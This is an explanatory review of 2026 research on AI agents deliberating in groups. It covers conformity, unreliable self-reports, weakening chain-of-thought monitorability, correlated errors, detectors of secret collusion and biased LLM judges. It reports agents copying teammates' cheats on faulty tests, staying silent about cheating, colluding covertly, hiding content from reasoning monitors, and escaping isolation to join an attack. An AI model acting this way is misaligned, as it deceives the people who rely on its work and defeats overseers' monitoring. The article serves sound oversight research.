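An agent that gives in to a majority may have been persuaded or may only be going along. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for traces of the abandoned answer inside models that had given in.

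Ni and Zou use questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the "bridge", and nobody in the conversation mentions it. The agent first answers alone, and the experiment continues only if its answer is right. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, the correct answer to a question with a different bridge (Italy). A moderator asks the agent to answer again. Just as the agent begins its new answer, Ni and Zou look for Spain in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

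This illustration comes from the paper, and it is a case where peers find it hard to change an agent's answer. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital. Most of the agents that gave in were answering questions such as which country a person's birth city is in.

To turn activations into words, Ni and Zou compared two methods. The logit lens takes the activations h at some middle layer and treats them as if they were the model's final output. The Jacobian lens first multiplies them by a matrix J:

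J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

J describes how a small change at that layer typically affects the last layer, so the Jacobian lens picks up words the model is on its way to producing. Each lens's score is the share of cases in which the bridge ranks among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary, minus the same share for an unrelated control entity. The vocabularies have at least 128,000 entries, so a top-100 rank is unlikely to occur by chance. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

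The table shows the results for agents that gave in. The last two columns cover cases in which the researchers had hidden the agent's first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in | Bridge score, Jacobian lens | Bridge score, logit lens | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
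| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the bridge to their own answer. Llama barely did so at first, but its score rose to 0.25 once its first answer was out of view. The hidden-answer test also rules out the explanation that the model was recovering Spain from the word "Madrid" earlier in the conversation. The model can work out the bridge from the question while it states the majority's answer.

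Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when its first answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it could see that answer. Most traces would not show that this design choice matters, and an agent asked why it had changed its mind would be unlikely to mention it.

### A represented premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou caution that a represented bridge does not show what the model believes. Reading about the Sagrada Familia may call up Spain automatically, even in a model that the peers have fully persuaded. As a stronger test, they checked whether the bridge could still affect the answer. They amplified the bridge's direction in the activations of agents that had given in and measured how often the original answer came back. At the most effective strength, it came back in 41% of cases with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they amplified an unrelated bridge. Amplifying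 the bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The two Qwen models therefore look more like agents that are going along with the group, though Ni and Zou chose the strength after seeing the results and treat this part as exploratory.

The absence of a bridge proves even less. In one control, a coordinator ordered the agents to state a given answer regardless of what they believed, and almost all complied. The bridge scores then fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. These agents had not been persuaded of the answer, and they could repeat it without working out their own.

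Several other parts of the project failed:

- Ni and Zou first tried to read the agent's preferred answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter. In a check where the preferred and stated letters were known to differ, the method ranked the preferred one first in none of 1,000 cases.
- In unscripted debates, they used the activations to infer which answer each agent favoured internally. In the first round, a vote on these inferred answers was no more accurate than a vote on the stated ones, and in three of the four models it never became so.
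- Only Llama produced enough agents that gave in during unscripted debate to analyse. There were 29, with a bridge score of 0.20.

The experiment also covers only facts that the model knew at every step, 3% to 9% of those available. The agents gave no reasons, so the results concern the sincerity of their answers more than the faithfulness of their explanations. The two are related, though, because if an agent gives in while its original premise remains active and usable, and then writes that it has reconsidered the facts, its account leaves something out.

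### Dividing up responsibility

After a failure, a company might ask each agent how responsible it was. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared such answers with the agents' actions. Two agents each chose one of nine locations. The more distant locations offered larger rewards but a greater risk of a predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result, and each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers ran 400 pairs of agents with cautious, neutral or bold personas, and compared them with 764 people who did the same task.

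Agents moved towards their partners' choices, as people did. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing were also less inclined to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation for agents was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, after the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. One could therefore infer almost nothing about how much an agent had compromised from how it allocated responsibility. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

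This is fairly weak evidence. The human correlation is modest too, and the agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people did, so their judgements did track one aspect of their behaviour. Nobody asked the agents why they had compromised. All of them ran on a single older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the personas may have made them unusually rigid.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

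Experiments on introspection give some support for asking agents about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model did, even though the second had trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model therefore seemed to have information about itself that an observer could not get from its outputs, but this advantage did not extend from simple tasks to more complex ones.

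In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. An observer reading only the conversation would have had no evidence of the inserted concept.

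These studies show that self-reports can contain information that outsiders lack, but not that a model can identify what caused a particular decision. The success rates are also low for auditing, though newer models may do better. Researchers could test this directly in groups by asking Worker A how it would have voted if its peers had recommended a hold, rerunning the deliberation with that change, and checking whether Worker A predicted its vote better than another model that had read the same trace.

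The best evidence on when self-reports predict behaviour comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific task, then gave them the task. In some runs, the questions and the task were in the same conversation. In others, the model did the task in a new conversation with no record of its answers. The table shows the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour.

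| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three behaviours was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. General personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing, so the result depends on asking about the specific behaviour. On implicit bias, the models that expressed the strongest intention to be fair in a given run tended to show more bias in that run, a pattern that also occurs in people.

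For going along with others, the behaviour closest to deliberation, the link between what models said and what they did disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. Their statements about it were fairly stable across conversations (a correlation of 0.59) but unrelated to their behaviour (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the earlier statement acts as a mild instruction while it remains in the conversation. If a company asks Worker A before a deliberation whether it will stand by its own findings, the answer may make Worker A more likely to do so. Asking the same question in a separate session would reveal little about how it behaves at work.

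Overall, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B, kept a positive link between self-report and behaviour across conversations. Okada and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, so a general failure to describe itself accurately can't explain its poor results on responsibility. Personas made self-descriptions more stable but didn't restore the link in any model that had lost it. A reviewer instructed to be sceptical may therefore consistently describe itself as sceptical without behaving that way.

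One objection to such studies is that they borrow questionnaires designed for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) addresses this with 300 new items about language models' habits, such as agreeing too readily or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Self-reports still failed to match behaviour, except on verbosity.

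### How readable reasoning is changing

Most current models write out some reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful to be useful. A monitor may catch an agent that writes "the tests fail, so I'll delete them" even if the text omits other influences on its decision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

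The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this advantage might not last. Further reinforcement learning could move the reasoning away from ordinary human language. Training that rewards good-looking answers could also affect the reasoning, since the same parts of a model may produce both. The outlook still seemed fairly good in March 2026. OpenAI found that models struggled when asked to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor.

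By the end of the year, the evidence had become less reassuring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from AISI, which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. One test measures the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI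 did not measure how often models do this unprompted.

The first of these trends directly affects faithfulness. When a model needs written steps to solve a problem, those steps are part of its reasoning, so a reader can learn from them how it reached the answer. But if the model can reach the answer without writing, the text need not reflect how it did so. A vote to release or hold is a small decision that a model can make without written steps, and the readouts in *Who Convinced Whom?* suggest that even small models often make such decisions before they start to write.

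OpenAI's own research points in the same direction. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can also increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction to keep reasoning readable, because it is a main goal of pretraining.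 According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the released model's reasoning already contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this with training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models they had not altered this way, the reasoning became a better predictor of unsafe responses. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing what caused it. Worker A's remark that the rounding fault is minor already predicts a vote for release, so training could reward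 the remark even though it doesn't mention the two messages Worker A had just read.

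## Do other agents supply independent evidence?

If Worker A's explanation leaves out the messages that changed its vote, the company could consult the other agents. Both workers and the reviewer favoured release by the end of the code review, but their views were not three independent pieces of evidence. The reviewer had relied on Worker B's report, Worker A had read messages from both, and none of them had opened the file with the refund bug.

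A second agent helps only if it is often right when the first is wrong. Suppose two agents each miss 20% of bugs. If their errors are independent, the second agent catches 80% of the bugs that the first one misses. That share falls to 64% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and to 8% if the correlation is 0.9.

### How many votes a group is worth

Statisticians express the same idea as an effective number of votes. For n agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

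effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance of their errors by n, while averaging correlated ones divides it only by the number of effective votes. Three agents count for 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1 votes, when ρ = 0.2, and for 3 / 2.8, or about 1.1, when ρ = 0.9. Adding agents soon stops helping, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 when ρ = 0.2 and about 1.1 when ρ = 0.9.

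ρ has to be the correlation between the agents' errors, because two agents that are always right also always agree, and that agreement is not a problem. Measuring ρ therefore requires questions with known answers. The formula also treats every pair of agents alike and only approximates how a majority vote behaves.

Agents' errors can correlate because models trained on similar text share misconceptions, or because agents copy one another's mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce shared misconceptions by using one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The three agents answered 1,754 questions separately and then debated for two rounds. They ended up split 2:1 on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

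He et al. attribute these lost answers to correlated errors, but the 25.5% doesn't show this. With three fully independent agents, each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the dissenter would also be right in 25% of splits. Better evidence comes from the questions on which neither side had the right answer. These made up 15.7% of the total, whereas the three independent agents would all be wrong on only 1.6%.

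### What happens when agents talk

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. Each agent first worked alone to assign a role to every character. The agents then debated one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

An agent that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority usually did not recover. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recovered in 3.6% of cases in one of its teams.

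Debate still greatly improved the results. Groups solved 17% of four-character puzzles before it and 69% after it, and their score on eight-character puzzles rose from 3% to 36%. Some of this gain may come from working through the puzzle step by step, since Wu and colleagues did not test a group whose agents did the same work without hearing one another.

Debate was less useful in Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025). *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* took a majority vote of three agents before they had exchanged any messages and again after two rounds of debate. The test covered ten different groups, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three kinds of question.

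| Questions | Groups that became less accurate | Average change | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 10 of 10 | −3.4 points | −8.0 | −0.8 |
| General knowledge | 7 of 10 | −3.4 points | −12.0 | +5.6 |
| School mathematics | 4 of 10 | +0.3 points | −6.8 | +4.4 |

Many of the individual changes are within the margin of error, but the pattern across tasks is plausible. An agent can check a peer's arithmetic or look for a contradiction in its logic. There is less to check in an answer to a commonsense question, so the agent may learn mainly how many of its peers disagree.

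Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce these changes. Each agent that gives in leaves any remaining dissenter more isolated, so deference can spread through a group.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied this kind of sycophancy. They looked at debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right, and counted how many failed to end in agreement on the right answer. On commonsense questions, 80 to 86% of two-agent debates failed in this way, as did 43 to 52% of three-agent debates. (The count includes debates that ended in continued disagreement, so not every failure was a surrender.)

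Agents that gave up correct answers more often also received higher sycophancy scores from GPT-5-mini, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weak evidence about causes, because GPT-5-mini was prompted to judge whether the agent had changed its response to match others, so the two measures partly count the same events.

A more direct test used instructions to set each agent's agreeableness on an eight-point scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". The worst groups usually consisted of very agreeable agents, and many of the best mixed troublemakers with peacemakers. But the best and worst combinations never differed by more than 5.9 points. On commonsense questions, no pair of Qwen agents matched the 85.5% that a single Qwen agent scored.

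### Can a group filter out harmful changes?

Ideally, a group of agents would keep the answer changes that correct a mistake and block those that introduce one. Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that a group cannot do this reliably with the information it already has. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so filtering out harmful changes requires identifying which original answers were right. The filter's accuracy therefore depends on how well the agents can recognise their own correct answers, which Hu calls self-knowledge.

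Hu measures self-knowledge with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Signals such as stated confidence scored 0.64 to 0.89, mostly in small open models, and a 72-billion-parameter model scored no higher. In seven of eight comparisons, the signals were no better at separating harmful from beneficial changes than at recognising correct first answers, and the one exception included only 35 changes.

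Two further tests support the argument. A classifier that read the agents' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better than chance. Hu also altered models' activations to make them trust their first answers more or less. Within the range that might be practical, harmful and beneficial answer changes rose or fell together.

The logic holds despite one small complication. On a multiple-choice question, an agent can switch from one wrong answer to another, which Hu's formula counts as beneficial. But blocking that switch does no harm, since the answer is wrong either way.

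The practical claim is less well supported, because an imperfect filter can still help if it blocks more harmful changes than beneficial ones. In one of Hu's data sets, 333 of 452 changes were harmful, so blocking every change would have saved 333 correct answers and lost at most 119 corrections. Harmful changes were probably more common than usual here, since Hu always showed the agent a panel of peers that disagreed with it.

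The limit also applies only to what the agents already know. Hu's agents saw how many peers had chosen another option, but no arguments or evidence. They abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when the panel was unanimous as when it was mixed. In the code review, Worker A could have opened the refund file before it voted, and what it found would not have depended on its self-knowledge. Hu draws the same conclusion and recommends adding information before agents revise, for example from an outside check or peers with different weaknesses.

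Groups that started mostly wrong rarely recovered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, they reached the right consensus in 0 to 32% of cases, depending on the run, compared with 71 to 100% for groups that started mostly right. Going from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. The stronger models in Wu and colleagues' puzzles overturned a wrong majority about a third of the time, so capable agents may do better when they can check the reasoning.

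### Signs of a failed deliberation

An auditor can look for these problems without asking any agent. The simplest way is to save each agent's answer before it reads the others, then compare the first vote with the last. A company could also repeat a sample of its runs without contact between the agents, as *Who Convinced Whom?* does, to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

When agents' first and last votes differ, an auditor who knows the right answers can count how many agents moved away from them. An auditor who doesn't can still use the trace to check whether agents moved towards the larger side and whether they consulted anything new first. Worker A was alone in opposing release, and it switched without opening another file or running another test. Its switch may have been reasonable, but it added no new evidence about the code.

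Quick agreement among agents is not good evidence that their answer is correct. Wu and colleagues found that groups with no majority at the start agreed less during the debate but gave more accurate final answers, even after accounting for their initial accuracy. On larger puzzles, groups agreed more but were less accurate. Longer debates leave more time to agree, which may partly explain the result for larger puzzles.

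The company could measure correlated errors by giving each agent the same 50 old releases with known bugs, preventing the agents from communicating, and recording which bugs each one misses. If the reviewer misses the same bugs as the workers, its approval adds little evidence, however carefully it reads their reports.

He and colleagues trained a program, made up of decision trees, to decide when to overrule a 2:1 majority. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position, whether it offered new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. The program learns which combinations of these features tend to occur when the dissenter is right.

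| Who decides | Majorities overruled | Correctly | Wrongly | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 48 | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 164 | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |

He and colleagues attribute the judge's poor result to blind spots it shares with the agents. The judge also overruled the majority more than three times as often as their program did, and they did not test a more cautious judge. The program also benefited from cut-offs chosen separately for each benchmark, using the same questions it was scored on. With one cut-off for all benchmarks, the gain shrinks to 1.1 points.

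The program improved the results even though its AUROC was 0.74, well within the range that Hu reports for self-knowledge. A filter can therefore be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to recover most dissenters. This one recovered 39 of 175, and it has no effect when all the agents agree on a wrong answer, as they did about the release.

### Peers as assessors

Agents can also score one another's work without debating it. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them, and score every answer from 1 to 10. The main ranking left out the scores that models gave their own answers.

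The researchers then applied the same scoring to questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA, models' average scores from their peers correlated with their accuracy at 0.90, while the scores they gave themselves correlated at 0.54. On mathematics problems, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.87.

This is good evidence that peers can rank models, but it doesn't show that a single peer judges a model better than the model judges itself, because each peer score averages 11 judges and each self-score comes from one. The 12 models also differed markedly in how harshly they scored. That matters more for self-scores, because each comes from a different judge, whereas nearly the same panel scores every model in the peer ranking.

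The scores were also affected by factors that had little to do with quality. Most models rated their own answers higher than their peers rated them. Revealing which model had written an answer raised some models' scores and lowered others', so peer reviews are safer when reviewers aren't told who wrote each answer. One model scored 0.39 points higher when its answer always came first than when the order was random.

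Auditing a failure requires judging particular answers, and peers were less reliable at this than at ranking models. On 540 answers to the questions the models had written, the average peer score had a correlation of 0.52 with one researcher's ratings. Eleven of the answers the researcher checked accepted a false premise about a conference, the kind of shared mistake that a panel of similar models may also miss.

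The judges' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.61. With that number, the formula for effective votes would reduce 11 judges to about 1.6. This estimate is too pessimistic because judges also agree when they are both right. Margalit and colleagues did not measure the correlation between the judges' errors.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can share misconduct as well as mistakes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong result, so correct code could not pass. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually marked each submission as accepted or rejected. The marking was automatic, so code that cheated to pass the faulty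 test counted as accepted.

The table combines results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat without any mark | 64% |
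| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |

Among other models, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that such rankings may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

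The effect seems to occur partly because cheating appears to be allowed. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told, in one added sentence, that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Agents can also get a working method from the record, which may be why they copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

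Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any marks. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none did.

The habit also faded when a new agent took over. Some agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Their cheating rate was 70% if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When a new agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

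Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task included a test that agents could not pass honestly, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. However, several agents can submit code that passes every test without providing separate evidence that the code works. An agent that has copied a teammate's cheat is also unreliable at reporting it in an audit.

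### Do agents report a cheating teammate?

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested this with 420 teams working on similar impossible tasks. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth member that the researchers controlled. In a third of the teams, the fourth member said in the chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone does this. In another third, it said that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

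The admission had a much smaller effect on cheating than in Vaid's experiments. Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the admission, compared with 62.9% when the fourth member was silent and 55.7% after the honest message. Four of the seven models had little room to change, because two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases when the fourth member was silent, 98% after the admission and 45% after the honest message. The agents also had different tasks and saw only a message, so they had no code to copy.

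In teams where an agent admitted cheating, about 126 of the 420 agents (30%) mentioned it in their final report to the user. The two Claude models wrote 108 of these reports, mentioning the cheating in 90% of their cases, compared with 6% for the other five models. Some agents didn't report it because they hadn't seen the admission; 88, including all those running on GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message containing it. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat did not reliably change how often they reported the cheating.

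Agents almost never confronted the cheat directly. They posted 11 messages across the 140 teams. In two of the messages, a Claude Opus agent urged the teammate to tell its user. None of the 11 expressed agreement with the cheat.

This silence is different from shielding, because nobody asked the agents about their teammate and they had no reason to protect it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they would lie on its behalf. The models that reported the cheat never cheated themselves, while those that cheated most often rarely reported it. If a whole group runs on a model that cheats often, its agents may therefore also fail to report each other's cheating.

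### Testing detectors for collusion

When agents secretly coordinate, their agreement may look independent. Some researchers try to detect such agents with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's activations, and have reported near-perfect scores. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that these scores can be misleading. In the paper's main test, groups of three to eight agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. Some agents have secret instructions to push the group towards a particular option.

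Scoring a detector after the vote can be misleading. A simple rule that checks who voted for the secret option reaches an AUROC of 0.99 at that point, but it detects nothing before the vote, when a warning could still change the outcome.

Detectors may also detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to follow it. Earlier tests compared agents that obeyed the instruction with agents that had never seen it. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received it and refused. A published probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

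Comparisons with monitors that read only the conversation can mislead too, because the conversation may contain no evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the secret option in public before the vote. At a false alarm rate of 1%, even the best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts.

Activations do contain some information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. With the instruction removed, the probe separated agents that colluded from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.73. Used as a monitor, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at the same 1% false alarm rate.

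## How often outside evaluators are wrong

Agents copy one another's answers, and sometimes one another's cheating, which is a good reason to use an evaluator from outside the group. But outside evaluators also make mistakes. The false alarm rates given earlier ranged from 2.4% for AgentForesight-7B to 86% for GPT-4.1. An evaluator usually has to read the agents' discussion to work out what went wrong, and that discussion can distort its judgement.

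### Ratings that change when the answer does not

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether a judge rates an answer differently after seeing the discussion behind it. An agent first answered a question in one to three sentences. It then read six statements, which the researchers had written and attributed to different named people, and answered again. The six people either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. An LLM judge rated the agent's second answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once without the six statements and once with them. The answer was the same both times, so any systematic change in the rating came from the judge.

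The experiment used 1,500 questions from three benchmarks. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served as both agents and judges. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers on one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

Most judges changed their ratings after seeing the statements, but not in the same direction. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, six correct statements multiplied its odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed its ratings, and Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite of Mistral-7B. These four may have been comparing the answer with the statements, rating it higher beside false claims and lower beside accurate ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because the statistical model includes whether the six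 people were right but not whether the answer agreed with them.

Comparing systems is risky when a judge sees only the final answer from one group of agents and the whole deliberation from another, since the difference in scores may come from what the judge read. Averaging several judges' scores can hide the problem, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The judges also disagreed when they saw only the answer. The four open models' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.235. To check the scale itself, Guerra and colleagues had these models rate the benchmarks' own correct and incorrect answers.

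| | Average rating of correct answers | Average rating of wrong answers | Correct answers rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the answer key | 3.91 | 2.32 | 73.3% |
| With the answer key | 4.90 | 1.60 | 97.5% |

If a company treated every rating below 4 as a failure, the judges would wrongly flag about 27% of correct answers when they didn't have the key and 2.5% when they did. Larger judges would probably do better.

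### Honest reports counted as errors

A judge can also blame an agent for a mistake that the agent was pointing out. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The original judge received six facts about the trip and flagged any that an agent's output contradicted. When the agents could read all of one another's messages, the average share of flagged facts rose from 29% to 55%. Rodrigues first took this to mean that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates.

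However, the judge did not distinguish between making a false statement and reporting one. If the planner wrote that the booking record named Lisbon although the task said Barcelona, the judge counted a contradiction. Rodrigues therefore had three models from different companies relabel the saved outputs. For each fact, they recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value or attributed it to another source. The table shows the results for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

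| Average share of the six facts | No messages between agents | All messages shared |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge found a contradiction | 28.9% | 55.4% |
| Output asserted or attributed a wrong value | 27.3% | 47.3% |
| Output asserted a wrong value | 12.5% | 10.4% |

Sharing messages made the agents mention wrong values much more often, but it did not make them assert those values more often. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 gave the wrong city only as someone else's claim, and one gave the correct city. The original judge also penalised the planner for noticing a gap in its own notes, which covered only part of the trip. When the agents exchanged no messages, the judge flagged the trip's length in all of the planner's outputs, although the planner asserted a wrong length in only 5% of them.

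The evidence is limited because this comparison used only ten trials with shared messages, the agents were told to point out discrepancies, and no person has yet checked the new labels. Some errors may also have spread, since Llama teammates asserted the wrong city in 2 of 40 outputs. In a later set of trials, the result depended on how strictly Rodrigues combined the verdicts of two Claude judges. Still, most of the original increase came from the scoring.

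In the code review, a careful reviewer might have written that Worker B claimed 20 files but had opened 14. A judge that looks for the false number would find it in both the reviewer's message and Worker B's. If the company then used these scores to choose or train its agents, it would favour reviewers that keep quiet about their colleagues' mistakes. The error also grows as agents communicate more, making those groups look less accurate.

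### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own work or that of closely related models. Margalit and colleagues found it in ratings of written answers, as described earlier, but there is little recent evidence on whether it affects audits of agents.

Guerra and colleagues removed every rating where the judge and agent came from the same model family. On every benchmark, each of the four open judges still shifted in the same direction after seeing the six statements. Favouritism therefore doesn't explain the direction of these shifts, but the test did not measure whether judges gave related models higher scores overall. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, leave for later work the question of whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company.

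A real investigation gives only a hint. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three people investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They delegated much of the reading to AI models and used about $400,000 in computing credits. In a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, they warned that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. This could be self-preference, but the model might adopt the perspective of another company's agent just as readily.

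### Accuracy on agent traces

Most tests of AI auditors concern reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the intended task. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public collections of such cases and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 responses from six of the collections. Each model estimated the probability that a given response was reward hacking. In the last two columns, any estimate above 50% counts as an alarm.

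| Auditor | AUROC | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
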